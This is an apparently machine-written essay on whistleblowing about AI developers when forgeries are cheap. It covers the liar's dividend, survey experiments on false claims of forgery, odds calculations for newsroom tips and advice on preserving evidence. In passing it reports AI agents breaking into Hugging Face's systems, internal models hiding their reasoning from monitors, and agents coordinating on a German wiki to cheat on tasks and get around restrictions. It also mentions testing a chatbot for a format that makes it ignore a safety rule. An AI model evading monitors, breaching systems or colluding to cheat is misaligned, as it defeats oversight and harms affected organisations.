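# Keeping whistleblowing about AI developers credible when forged documents are cheap

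## Why cheap forgery matters for reports about AI developers

A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. In the AI industry this is usually a current or recent worker at a frontier developer. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, though each law sets its own threshold. Such insiders have described shortened safety tests, incidents their employers kept quiet and warnings executives set aside. Most spoke to journalists, many withheld their names, and some handed over internal documents.

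Anyone with a chatbot and an image generator can now make a plausible internal document in minutes. A newsroom that trusts a forgery may harm a company that did nothing wrong. Distrust of such documents may also lead newsrooms to turn away an engineer with a real one, and a company that doesn't want to discuss a real document can claim it was forged.

### What insiders can see and what they can show

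In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak duties to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account until governments oversee them effectively.

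Results of tests on unreleased models are the clearest example, because nobody outside the company can run the tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that the newest internal models had proved difficult or impossible to control in tests and that some had hidden their reasoning from human monitors. An OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold models back even if that hurt the company. Neither reply lets outsiders check the test results.

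Insiders also know how long the tests took. In April 2025 eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. According to the summary in *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of cases from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into an earlier six-month window, and the company had tested earlier versions of the models rather than the ones it released. Readers of the published safety report could not have noticed either problem.

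Incidents at AI developers can also be hard to see from outside. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three advocates of stronger whistleblower protection, reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Objections inside the company are even harder to see. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which Business Standard (2026) carried under the same title, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release date.

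Those emails are one kind of evidence that an insider may hold. Chat messages also show who knew what and when, usually in less guarded language. Internal reports set out test results or policies in detail. Logs, the automatic records of what a computer system did, can show an incident that no one wrote a memo about. Testimony, an insider's own account of what they saw, requires no files, but the listener has to believe that the insider was there.

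The insider can take this evidence to the company, a regulator, a journalist or the public. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to set up an internal process through which covered staff can report anonymously and get monthly updates, according to *Whistleblowing in Focus*, a survey by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool for reports under the EU's AI Act. The signatories of the 2024 letter went straight to the public.

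These recipients differ widely in how well they can spot a forgery. A company can search its own mail server and often know the same day. A regulator may be able to demand the original. A reporter has to ask around, compare evidence and infer, and someone looking at a screenshot on a phone can do very little. Most of the difficulty arises because the company accused in a document is also the party best placed to settle whether it is real.

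### The liar's dividend

Before text generators were any good, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that convincing fakes would make genuine evidence easier to deny. *Deep Fakes* (Chesney and Citron, 2019) mainly covers synthetic audio and video of real people, and most of the harms it lists come from fakes that people believe. The last harm on the list, the "liar's dividend", arises once the public knows that convincing fakes exist. A person caught on a genuine recording can then call it fake and expect some of the audience to believe the denial. Chesney and Citron argued that this benefit to liars grows as efforts to teach the public about the danger succeed.

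The liar's dividend is what a person or company gains by calling genuine evidence fake when fakes are known to be common. Applying the idea to documents rather than video takes some care, because video used to be hard to fake and its loss of credibility was new, whereas anyone with a typewriter and a letterhead could already invent a memo. AI tools can also write fluently in a company's own jargon, produce matching supporting material (a staff badge, a reply chain, a screenshot of the chat in which someone shared the memo) and make fifty versions in an afternoon. Experiments on false denials have begun to address whether this raises the dividend for documents by much.

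### Three failures

Cheap forgery can spoil a report in three ways, and a remedy for one of them can make another worse.

People may believe a fake. On 30 November 2026 a Medium blog with no other posts published a supposed transcript of a phone call in which the French president and the British prime minister plotted to prolong the war in Ukraine. Three days later Russia summoned both countries' ambassadors over it. Lead Stories' *What We Know About Alleged Transcript Of Telephone Call* (2026) reports that both governments called the document fake and that Downing Street said the two men had not spoken that day. The person who posted it named no source and did not explain why the original was in Japanese. All of this points to a forgery, though a government embarrassed by a real transcript might well have emailed the same short denial.

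AI developers are easy targets for forgery because outsiders expect their internal documents to be alarming and cannot see the real ones. By AIWI's account, Meta's shares fell about 3.2% after anonymous engineers described trouble with an unreleased model in May 2025. A forged memo could cause a similar loss at a company with no such trouble. Forgers have also targeted reporters directly, as a supposed insider at a food-delivery company did in January 2026. The remedy is to test documents before publishing them, which includes giving the company a fair chance to respond.

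The opposite failure is that people dismiss a genuine report. Liars can cause this by calling real evidence fake (the liar's dividend), but honest people can cause it too. A spokesperson may truthfully say that they have not found the document, and readers may take this to mean it is fake. An honest fact-checker can also go wrong. When an image of a supposed memo from Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, spread online in November 2026, a reporter ran it through four detection tools, all of which pointed to AI. One of them, which looks for a watermark (a hidden mark that some AI tools put in their output), indicated that someone had made or edited the image with OpenAI's tools. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo* (2026) reasonably concluded that the memo was not authentic. But a photograph of a real memo could produce the same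 watermark result if a whistleblower had used an AI tool to tidy or redact it. Steps taken when the insider first saves the document help prevent this failure by letting others check the evidence later without relying on the company's word.

A genuine report can also be overlooked without anyone calling it fake, if it arrives with twenty others that look just as good and the reporter has time for only two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newsroom's checks pass 95% of genuine documents and 10% of forgeries. If the newsroom receives one forgery for every genuine document, a document that passes is genuine about 90% of the time (0.95 out of 0.95 + 0.10). With twenty forgeries for every genuine document, that falls to about 32% (0.95 out of 0.95 + 2.00), even though the checks haven't changed. The newsroom could tighten its checks until only 1% of forgeries pass. If the stricter checks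 pass only 60% of genuine documents, a document that passes is genuine 75% of the time at the same twenty-to-one ratio, but the newsroom turns away four in ten real whistleblowers.

This kind of flooding can be deliberate. Chesney and Citron discuss a scenario from Harvard's Belfer Center in which an adversary steals real documents and releases them mixed with forgeries, perhaps with fake audio to support the forgeries. They also expected that people would set traps for news organisations and that editors would become slower to report real events as a result. Better detectors help somewhat against a flood, but it probably helps more to give genuine insiders a way to show that they are insiders before anyone reads the document.

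### How often insiders speak anonymously

Between March 2025 and February 2026, AIWI tracked 30 selected anonymous disclosures and classed 16 as being about AI safety. It compared these with six named whistleblowers from nearly a decade, including Frances Haugen of Facebook and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI, and concluded that anonymous reporting had become far more common.

According to AIWI's *Case Studies*, its staff searched for all known whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies, found more than 70, and had published 22 by March 2026. They worked from news articles, congressional records and other public sources, and asked the whistleblowers to review the texts, but did not contact the companies. Because AIWI chose the cases, the count cannot be used to calculate a rate or establish a trend, and a year of press stories is not quite comparable to a decade of individual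 biographies.

The safety label is also loose, since the 16 cases include delays in OpenAI's Stargate data-centre venture and federal employees' reports that officials were using xAI's chatbot Grok to scan staff messages for disloyalty. One case, about subpoenas that OpenAI sent to nonprofit critics, relies largely on named sources. The totals by company are also inconsistent, with six cases attributed to OpenAI and five to xAI in AIWI's summary but seven and six in its own list. The count still establishes that, within a single year, anonymous insiders supplied major news organisations with more than a dozen substantial stories about four AI developers.

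Some of the stories had visible consequences. An anonymous Meta employee gave Reuters an internal policy document of some 200 pages that allowed chatbots to engage children in "sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the US Senate opened an investigation. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, later corroborated the story about OpenAI's shortened tests. AIWI also lists a French police raid on xAI's offices, which came days after former employees had spoken to the Washington Post. That raid was probably already planned, since police don't usually plan one in days.

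The Meta case shows how much a company's confirmation matters. Once Meta confirmed the document, the argument moved immediately from whether the policy existed to whether it was acceptable. It is unclear what would have happened if Meta had called the document a forgery. None of AIWI's sixteen summaries mentions a company making that claim. Only about five involve internal documents, messages or screenshots, and the rest seem to depend mainly on what people told reporters. For AI developers, then, the liar's dividend is so far mostly a potential problem, and it is easier to prepare for it now than after a company has used it successfully.

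### Why anonymity makes it harder

Most people who stay anonymous have good reason to. Six of the thirteen signatories of the 2024 letter withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They feared retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit, for making a report. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 will not have eased that fear among their successors. The researchers dispute the company's account of what they did.

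A report is more credible when its source is named. Readers can ask whether she was in a position to know, whether she has a grudge and whether she has been right before, and she can respond if the company denies the story. Readers cannot check an anonymous source in these ways, and the source cannot respond in public, so it is hard for outsiders to tell a frightened engineer from a competent hoaxer. The accused company can also fairly complain that it is hard to rebut someone whose job, dates of employment and motives it does not know.

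The problem is less severe when a source is anonymous to readers but known to the reporter, who has seen a staff badge and checked an employment history. This was probably true in many of AIWI's cases, where the press cited "people familiar with the matter". A source whom even the reporter cannot identify is much less credible. Having many sources also helps. More than 30 current and former xAI workers spoke to Business Insider for one story in 2025, and a hoaxer would struggle to invent 30 people who could get through an interview. But sources corroborate each other only if their knowledge is independent. If 30 people all read the same message on the company's chat system, they count as little more than one source.

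When a source is anonymous, the evidence that would make their report credible also tends to expose them. In February 2026 a single unnamed source revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal messages, email and documents. Staff fed it news articles, and it matched the wording against internal text to find who had access to the leaked information. The more exactly a newspaper quotes a memo, the easier the quotation is for readers to believe and for such a tool to trace. A careful source will therefore paraphrase, crop and retype, and each step removes details that a checker could have used. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* warns that a company can investigate an anonymous source, narrow down who it might be, and sometimes identify them.

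### What a file can show

Authentication means showing that a document is what it is said to be. Four technical terms come up constantly in that work.

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes, even a comma. If an insider lodges a hash with a lawyer in March and the file still matches it in June, nobody has altered the file since March. The match is no evidence about anything before then, so the file could already have been a forgery when it was hashed.

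A digital signature is a code made with a secret key. It lets anyone check that a file was signed by whoever held the key and has not changed since. This is far stronger evidence than a letterhead, but someone can steal the key, and a screenshot of a signed message does not include the signature.

Metadata is data stored with a file, such as its author, date and software. It can expose a clumsy forgery, such as a memo dated a year before the software that produced it existed. But anyone can edit metadata. It can also identify the source, so anyone passing a file on has to consider that risk first.

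Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what was done to it. A complete record covers every step from the company's system to the reader, and few leaks have anything close to that. Chesney and Citron cautioned that metadata relevant to a fake's provenance may still not be enough to identify the person who made it.

An episode from 2026 shows what provenance can and cannot establish. In late August, researchers found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on a German-language wiki for programmers. The agents had turned the site into a message board for swapping ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. About half had signed with names such as "OpenAIResearcher", which proves little by itself because a prankster could have picked the same name, so the researchers checked public server logs. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and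 OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the episode. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) also cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Within days the company acknowledged that its agents had used the wiki to coordinate (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*).

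Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at the wider pattern of agent activity but had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. A company spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident. No server log could settle that dispute. If one of the four had produced an email in which a lawyer asked an investigator to stop writing things down, perfect authentication would show only that the lawyer sent it. The lawyer might have wanted to conceal the matter, or might have been giving routine advice before litigation. Someone would have to read the rest of the thread and talk to the people on it to find out which.

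## How much a false claim of forgery gains

Chesney and Citron predicted the liar's dividend but did not measure it. *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, reports the first measurements, from five survey experiments on politicians' claims, run between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. A politician who falsely claims misinformation gains a modest amount of support when the story is written and usually little when it is on video. A later German experiment casts some doubt on the video result, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test on a company that calls a leaked document forged.

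### Politicians who call true stories false

Each participant read about or watched one of four real incidents in which a politician made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Two of the politicians were Democrats and two were Republicans, and all four had left office by the time of the study. Where the researchers compared text with video, the text was a transcript of the same clip. Most participants then saw a reply that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician. The researchers told all participants about the deception at the end.

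One kind of false reply sowed uncertainty. Its central line was "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there", as quoted in Williamson's summary for the research network EGAP, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. Another kind rallied supporters by blaming opponents who would say anything to hurt the politician. Participants then rated how far they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers into one index. The table gives the gain on that index in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread.

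| Evidence and date | Compared with | Sowing uncertainty | Rallying supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | Silence | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Text, November 2022 (repeat) | Silence | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Text, four experiments pooled | Silence | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | Silence | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Video, November 2022 (repeat) | Silence | No clear gain | 0.14 |
| Text, October 2021 | Apology | 0.10 | Not tested |

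A gain of 0.2 lifts an average participant above roughly 58% of the comparison group. That is a medium-sized effect for political psychology, and a large one for a reply of a sentence or two. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read the story and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either false reply. In the November 2022 repeat, that share fell from 58% to about 49%.

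The rallying reply gained 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and 0.17 among people from the opposing party, although the researchers had expected it to work mainly on the politician's own party. A speaker therefore doesn't need devoted followers to benefit from this kind of claim, which matters for companies because few have them.

Video was harder to deny. In the first experiment, neither reply clearly helped the politician when participants had watched a video of the remark. The rallying reply did help when the experiment was repeated just after the 2022 midterm elections. By then the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had dropped from 22% to 8%. Schiff and colleagues suggest that growing familiarity with deepfakes, the heat of the election or differences between the two samples could explain the change. They also point out that the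 comparison between text and video is flawed, because the politician only called the text story false and misleading but had to call the video a deepfake, a bolder and perhaps less plausible claim.

A leaked memo is mostly text, and most readers see only a few lines of it quoted in a news story. It is probably less persuasive than video, although a photograph of a screen or a scan with a letterhead might persuade some readers the way video does.

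The effect of the false replies on belief is less clear. Three of the experiments found no significant effect on belief in the story. The researchers suspected that their question was ambiguous, because "the story" could mean either the scandal or the politician's version of it, so in the last experiment they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. With no reply, 44% agreed, compared with 35% or 36% after a false reply. A rise in the share of people who said they were unsure accounted for more than half of that drop, and the rise in outright disbelief was smaller. Someone who falsely claims forgery can therefore gain without convincing many people that the document is forged, as long as enough of them stop being sure that it is real.

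The October 2021 experiment bears most directly on whether AI has changed anything, because it compared the uncertainty reply with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Both did better than an apology, but only the uncertainty reply's advantage was statistically significant, and the difference between the two replies (0.06 standard deviations) could easily be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that today's liars may gain little more than liars always have. Plain denials may also work better than they used to, because audiences now think of fakes without being prompted. An experiment that began in 2021 can't show which explanation is right.

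One experiment offers only weak evidence that fact-checking cancels the gain. Some participants saw the uncertainty reply followed by a statement that the politician's claim of misinformation was false, and their support was about the same as with no reply. But the reply alone had raised support by only 0.08 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, so there was little gain to cancel. The fact-checkers in the experiment also knew the truth, whereas a fact-checker looking at an internal memo from a frontier developer needs something to check it against, and the company may hold the only other copy.

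The replies did not lower participants' general trust in the media compared with silence. That trust was already low, with 23% to 33% of participants in the comparison groups saying they trusted the media.

### Genuine video that people doubted

A study from Würzburg has since challenged the weak result for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, noted that the earlier participants had found half of the American videos somewhat familiar, and familiar material is easier to believe. They therefore showed German speakers genuine clips of two US state politicians they were unlikely to know. Both politicians slurred their words, and participants had to imagine seeing the clip on social media with the claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. The researchers removed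 careless answers, which left 182 people, most of them students.

On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. That gap is around one standard deviation, about ten times the gap the American researchers had found between a false reply and an apology in response to written stories.

Much of this gap comes from comparing the deepfake claim with an apology. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that the politician was drunk at work, which is likely to lower leadership ratings. No group saw the clip without a reply, so the experiment cannot show whether a deepfake claim works better than silence. Grohmann and colleagues also estimated how much of the gap arose because participants believed the video was manipulated. That belief explained 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference, or about a sixth. The true share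 may be higher, since a single question about manipulation is a crude measure, but most of the advantage seems to have come from not confessing.

Participants' doubts about the clips are more worrying than the leadership scores. On a scale where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated, one of the two genuine videos scored 5.2 after the deepfake claim and 4.1 when the politician had supposedly apologised for it. The other scored 4.1 and 3.3 respectively. So people were willing to suspect real footage even when the person in it had admitted it was real.

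The problem with apologies does not arise in a Dutch experiment whose comparison group saw no response. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 people a genuine video of Frans Timmermans, then a European commissioner, speaking about climate policy. Some then read a fake fact-check which said either that the video contained inaccurate claims or that it was a deepfake. Both labels made the video less credible, and the effect was still present three days later. A fake fact-check shown three days after the video also reduced its credibility. Participants found the deepfake label less believable than the inaccuracy label, but it reduced the video's credibility about as much. Their support for the policy did not change.

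In that experiment the false claim came from a supposed third party, so the person or company that benefits does not have to make it. Goldstein and Lohn had raised this possibility for election campaigns in *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* (2024). A candidate who personally calls a real recording fake gets the most attention, but also takes the most damage if someone proves it real. A staff member, a supporter or an anonymous account can make the same claim at less risk. The candidate also takes less risk by saying only that nobody knows what to trust any more.

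None of these researchers collected data after early 2024. Image and video generators have improved greatly since then, and far more people use them. Chesney and Citron's argument implies that false claims of forgery should now work better than the experiments found. That seems likely, but audiences may have heard the excuse often enough to discount it.

### What changes when the accused is a company

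The closest evidence on companies concerns ordinary denials. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) had 282 students at a Swedish university read newspaper articles about an invented energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. For some students the accusation was unproven. Others read that hidden-camera footage showed one of the company's executives bribing an official, and saw a still from the footage. The company then either apologised or denied everything.

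Even against the footage, denial left students with a better opinion of the company's integrity and goodwill than an apology did, although the researchers had expected an apology to work better when the evidence was strong. Denial did no worse than an apology on the company's perceived ability or on students' willingness to trust it. The company did not call the footage fake, and apologizing for bribery also means admitting to it, so this is only indirect evidence about claims of forgery. It does suggest that a flat corporate denial can work even when the evidence looks conclusive.

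The gain from a false claim of forgery may not last. *Debunking the myth of denial's effectiveness in crisis communication* (Coombs, Holladay and Claeys, 2016) argues that earlier experiments overstated the benefit of denial because they stopped too soon. The study continued the story until someone established who was responsible. When an organisation had denied responsibility and then turned out to be to blame, its reputation suffered and people were angrier. Organisations that had taken positive action fared better than those that had denied the problem or said nothing. A company that falsely calls a document forged is therefore betting that nobody will prove it real before people stop paying attention.

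Falsely calling a document a forgery is riskier for a frontier developer than for a politician whose remark only one person recorded. An internal memo usually has an author, several recipients and a copy on a server. If the company lies about it, any recipient can come forward with a second copy, and regulators and courts may also be able to demand the original. These risks don't do much to deter a vaguer statement, such as that the company can't verify the document and that AI makes such things easy to fabricate. That statement may be entirely true, and it closely resembles the reply about uncertainty that worked in the American experiments.

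The audience differs too. The American researchers measured willingness to vote for someone, whereas a whistleblower at an AI developer needs an editor to publish or a regulator to open an inquiry. Whatever they think of the company, editors and regulators must be confident enough in the document to spend time and take legal risks on it, so doubt that would barely affect a voter could stop them. But they can investigate, which the participants in an online survey could not.

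Schiff and colleagues also removed news banners and other signs of a story's source from their experiments, so that participants would respond to the politician. In real life, readers see which newspaper vouches for a document, and that should limit the gain from a false denial among people who trust the newspaper. Anonymity has the opposite effect, because a company can attack an unnamed insider as well as the document. Fuoli and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by Griffin and others in which people thought better of an accused company when the accusation came from a source with little credibility.

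Openly claiming in court that evidence is fake has not worked well so far. When the family of a man who died in a Tesla that crashed in self-driving mode sued the company, Tesla's lawyers argued that recorded remarks by Elon Musk about the safety of self-driving cars might be deepfakes. The argument failed, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's (2025) summary of a report on AI evidence. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, knew of only a few such attempts, none of them successful. Starling Lab (2026) found that very few deepfakes had turned up in court, but that parties had begun to call authentic evidence fake without offering any support.

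A false claim of forgery can help the side that makes it even if it fails. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper about the International Criminal Court, argues that a claim of fabrication can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges. The other side may have to find an expert, and the case may slow down. A newsroom has no judge to end the argument, and a story delayed three weeks for a forensic report may appear after the model it concerns has gone on sale.

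Jenkins and colleagues also describe a mock trial in which jurors considered real footage of an airstrike in Yemen. The jurors generally accepted the footage as authentic because an expert witness had vouched for it, and deepfakes were not central to their discussion. They were more troubled that the person who had filmed it could not testify, a problem that also arises with evidence from an anonymous whistleblower.

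A developer that is the victim of a forged memo also needs its denial to work. Research summarised in an emlyon business school article for managers found that false news about a company left readers' own opinions mostly unchanged, but readers assumed that other people now thought worse of it. Over time, people tend to move towards what they think others believe, and some customers may avoid the company. Schiff and colleagues worry that people who truthfully call a video a deepfake may gain no more from saying so than people who lie about a real one.

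### When effort counted as evidence

The work of producing a convincing memo used to deter most forgers. They had to learn how the company names its projects, who reports to whom and what a test report looks like, then write twenty pages without a mistake. Hardly anyone would do that to waste a reporter's time. A document's length and detail were therefore some evidence that it was real, even before anyone had checked its claims, as the technology journalist Casey Newton remarked after encountering the supposed food-delivery insider of January 2026.

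Economists call this a costly signal. It is informative because the people a reader wants to find can produce it more easily than the people the reader wants to avoid. Two studies of online hiring show what happens when anyone can produce such a signal easily.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied job applications on Freelancer.com, where a carefully written proposal used to help employers identify able workers. They fitted a model of the market to the data and simulated what would happen if written applications no longer revealed anything about ability. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how employers responded after a large platform gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The letters matched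 the job posts more closely, but the correlation between a close match and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. Experienced employers discounted the letters most. Employers turned instead to workers' past jobs on the platform, which the tool could not generate.

Hiring is an imperfect analogy, since most applicants who use such a tool are not impostors. But newsrooms have the same problem with unsolicited documents, and the employers' solution of giving less weight to the writing and more to who the person is and what they have done suits them too. This is harder on whistleblowers than on freelancers, who are happy to show a work history. An insider at an AI developer may have joined only eighteen months ago and be one of four people who could have seen the memo.

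### The same tip in odds

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) quantifies this loss for scientific results, and its reasoning applies equally to leaks. The more often fakes look convincing compared with genuine documents, the less a convincing appearance should persuade a reader. Genuine documents nearly always looked fairly convincing and still do, so the loss depends almost entirely on how much more often fakes now look convincing.

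It is easiest to work in odds, here the number of genuine tips for every fake one. The rule, a form of Bayes's theorem, is:

odds after seeing a feature = odds before × (share of genuine tips with the feature ÷ share of fakes with it)

The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose one in five tips to a newsroom is genuine, so the odds that a tip is genuine are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A detailed internal report comes with 60% of genuine tips. When such reports were hard to forge, only 1% of fake tips came with one.

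| Situation | Odds before | Ratio | Odds after | Chance the tip is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed report, 1% of fakes have one | 0.25 | 60 | 15 | 94% |
| Detailed report, 50% of fakes have one | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 23% |
| As above, with ten times as many fakes | 0.025 | 1.2 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 50% of fakes have a report, but this one passes a further check | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 94% |

The report in the second row could be word for word the same as the one in the first. It has lost its value because other people can now make convincing forgeries. Nobody knows what share of fake tips come with a good document, and many hoaxers are too lazy to make one. If the share were 10%, the chance that the tip is genuine would be 60%, which might justify a few phone calls but not publication.

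The odds also change for tips without a document. When only 1% of fakes had a detailed report, a tip without one had about a 9% chance of being genuine, compared with 94% for a tip with one. Once half of all fakes have one, the chances are 17% without a report and 23% with one. A reporter who still sorts tips by how impressive the attachments look is sorting almost at random, and is passing over insiders who were too afraid to copy anything.

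More of the same material does not help much, because ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. If one person with an image generator could have made the memo, the staff badge and the screenshot of colleagues discussing the memo, the badge and screenshot add little to the memo. A sharper scan of the memo is also no better evidence that the company wrote it. Kamitani and Shirakawa similarly argue that improving how a result looks after the data are recorded cannot add information about whether the result is true.

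In the last row of the table, a further check that genuine documents pass 50 times as often as fakes makes up the whole loss. The check might be an account from a second employee, whom the reporter found without the source's help and who describes the same memo unprompted. Detail has a new use here, because a memo that names a meeting, a date and a test server gives the reporter three things to ask about. But the check has to stay hard to fake. If forgers learn to pass it, the ratio of 50 shrinks as the ratio of 60 did.

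A check with a ratio of 50 may still turn away many genuine sources, as any strict check can. With ten times as many fakes, one such check raises the chance that a tip is genuine from 3% to only 60%, and the newsroom needs another, independent check to raise it much further.

Some checks may make leaked material less credible as they become common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) examines recordings that carry a signed record of their origin. As more genuine recordings carry one, people grow more suspicious of those that don't. If 90% of genuine recordings were signed and 30% of all recordings were fabricated, an unsigned recording that passed a strong detector would have only a 69% chance of being genuine. Insiders often have to remove these records to protect themselves, so a system that works well for everyone else could make their recordings less credible.

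The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much a company's denial changes what readers should believe. Suppose readers think that companies call 90% of fakes forged and falsely say the same of 10% of genuine documents. A claim of forgery then divides the odds that a document is genuine by nine. A document with a 94% chance of being genuine drops to about 63%, so readers should still lean towards believing it. One with a 23% chance drops to about 3%, and few editors would keep working on it. A false claim of forgery is therefore most likely to stop a report that nobody has managed to check. If companies came to deny genuine documents as readily as fakes, readers would learn nothing from a denial, and a developer would lose the quickest way to expose a real forgery.

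## Preserving evidence so that others can check it

How well others can check a report depends largely on what evidence the insider kept. She often has to decide what to keep months before she speaks to a reporter or regulator, when she doesn't yet know whether she ever will. If she only photographs a screen and then loses her job, she can't go back to get the original.

### Before copying anything

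An insider's first step is to talk to a lawyer, because copying a file can breach a confidentiality agreement, trade-secret law or privacy law even when her concern is sound. The rules depend on the country, the recipient and the file's contents. A conversation with a lawyer is also confidential in most countries, unlike one with a colleague. It is safer to call from a personal phone, away from the company's network, and to choose a lawyer who doesn't work for the company. An insider who waits three weeks for an appointment may find that the file has been moved, so she can write down its location while she waits.

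The lawyer can then help her decide what to keep. Keeping emails addressed to her is usually easier to justify than keeping a folder she opened out of curiosity. Some things are hardly ever worth taking, such as customers' conversations, passwords or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Taking them gives the company a legitimate grievance and may force it to treat the matter as a security breach, whatever her motives.

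A whistleblower often doesn't need a copy of a file. If she notes its title, location, author and date, and who else could open it, a regulator with the power to demand documents can ask for that exact file. These details are much less useful to a newspaper, which can't demand documents.

If a whistleblower is allowed to keep a file, the original is much better evidence than a picture of it. An email saved as a message file includes any digital signature and the headers, which are lines of routing information that mail programs normally hide, while a screenshot includes neither. A spreadsheet in its own format contains formulas and perhaps the names of the people who edited it, and printing it to PDF loses most of that. She should also leave one copy unopened and work from a duplicate, because some programs alter a file when they save it again.

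The original is also the version most likely to identify the whistleblower. Downloading it may leave an entry in an access log, and the file's metadata may include her name. One compromise is to leave the untouched original with the lawyer and show other people a redacted copy. A checker she trusts can then examine the original without it being published.

A whistleblower can take notes on whatever she can't copy. Notes are most useful if she writes them the same evening and separates what she saw from what colleagues told her. If she remembers more a week later, she should add a new entry with the new date and leave the old one unchanged. Notes make it harder to argue that she changed her account after reading the news, though they don't corroborate her memory, since she wrote them herself.

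The whistleblower also needs a record of who has held each file. For every handover, it should list the date, the two people involved, how they transferred the file, and the file's hash at the time. If a later copy has a different hash, the record narrows down where the change happened. The record also names everyone who helped her, so her lawyer should keep it, separately from the evidence.

### What outsiders can check

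The table ranks the evidence an insider at an AI developer may have, from easiest to hardest for an outsider to check. The ranking does not reflect how serious the allegation is.

| Evidence | What an outsider can do | What usually stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim about a released model | Run the same test | Whether the company knew |
| Signed email | Check the signature with the domain's public key | The context, and whether the email is true |
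| Logs | Compare them with logs that someone else keeps | Who was behind the activity |
| Shared document | Ask other people who could open it | Whether it was a draft, and whether anyone acted on it |
| Chat screenshot | Ask the people in the chat | Nearly everything, if they won't talk |
| Memory | Compare it with other people's accounts | Nearly everything, if there are no other accounts |

If an insider says that a chatbot ignores a safety rule whenever a request is in a certain format, anyone with an account can test the claim. Models vary in their answers, so the insider should record the exact wording, the model version, the settings, the date and how many attempts out of, say, fifty broke the rule. The company can change a model on its own servers overnight, so a careful reporter will run the test before asking for comment. Downloaded copies of a model don't change. Testing a model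 can't show whether anyone at the company knew about the problem, or how many days a safety evaluation lasted.

Logs are weaker evidence than signed emails because a log is usually a text file that anyone could have typed. A log becomes convincing when it matches a record that someone else holds, such as the German wiki's public server logs. A cloud provider or the victim of an incident may have similar records.

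A shared policy document that 400 employees can open is easier to corroborate than one that only four can open, and less dangerous to leak. Its version history might show who wrote what, but it is on the company's server.

Chat messages usually have no signature that an outsider can check, and screenshots of them are easy to fake. A screenshot still gives a reporter a channel, a time and some names to ask about. The whistleblower's memory ranks last as evidence, although much of the reporting on AI developers has relied on it. Its advantage is that she doesn't have to copy anything.

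A report that was attached to a signed email ranks higher in the table. It is much stronger evidence than the same report on its own, because the signature normally covers attachments too. Signed email is also unusual because it is both easy to check and likely to show what executives knew.

### How a mail server signs an email

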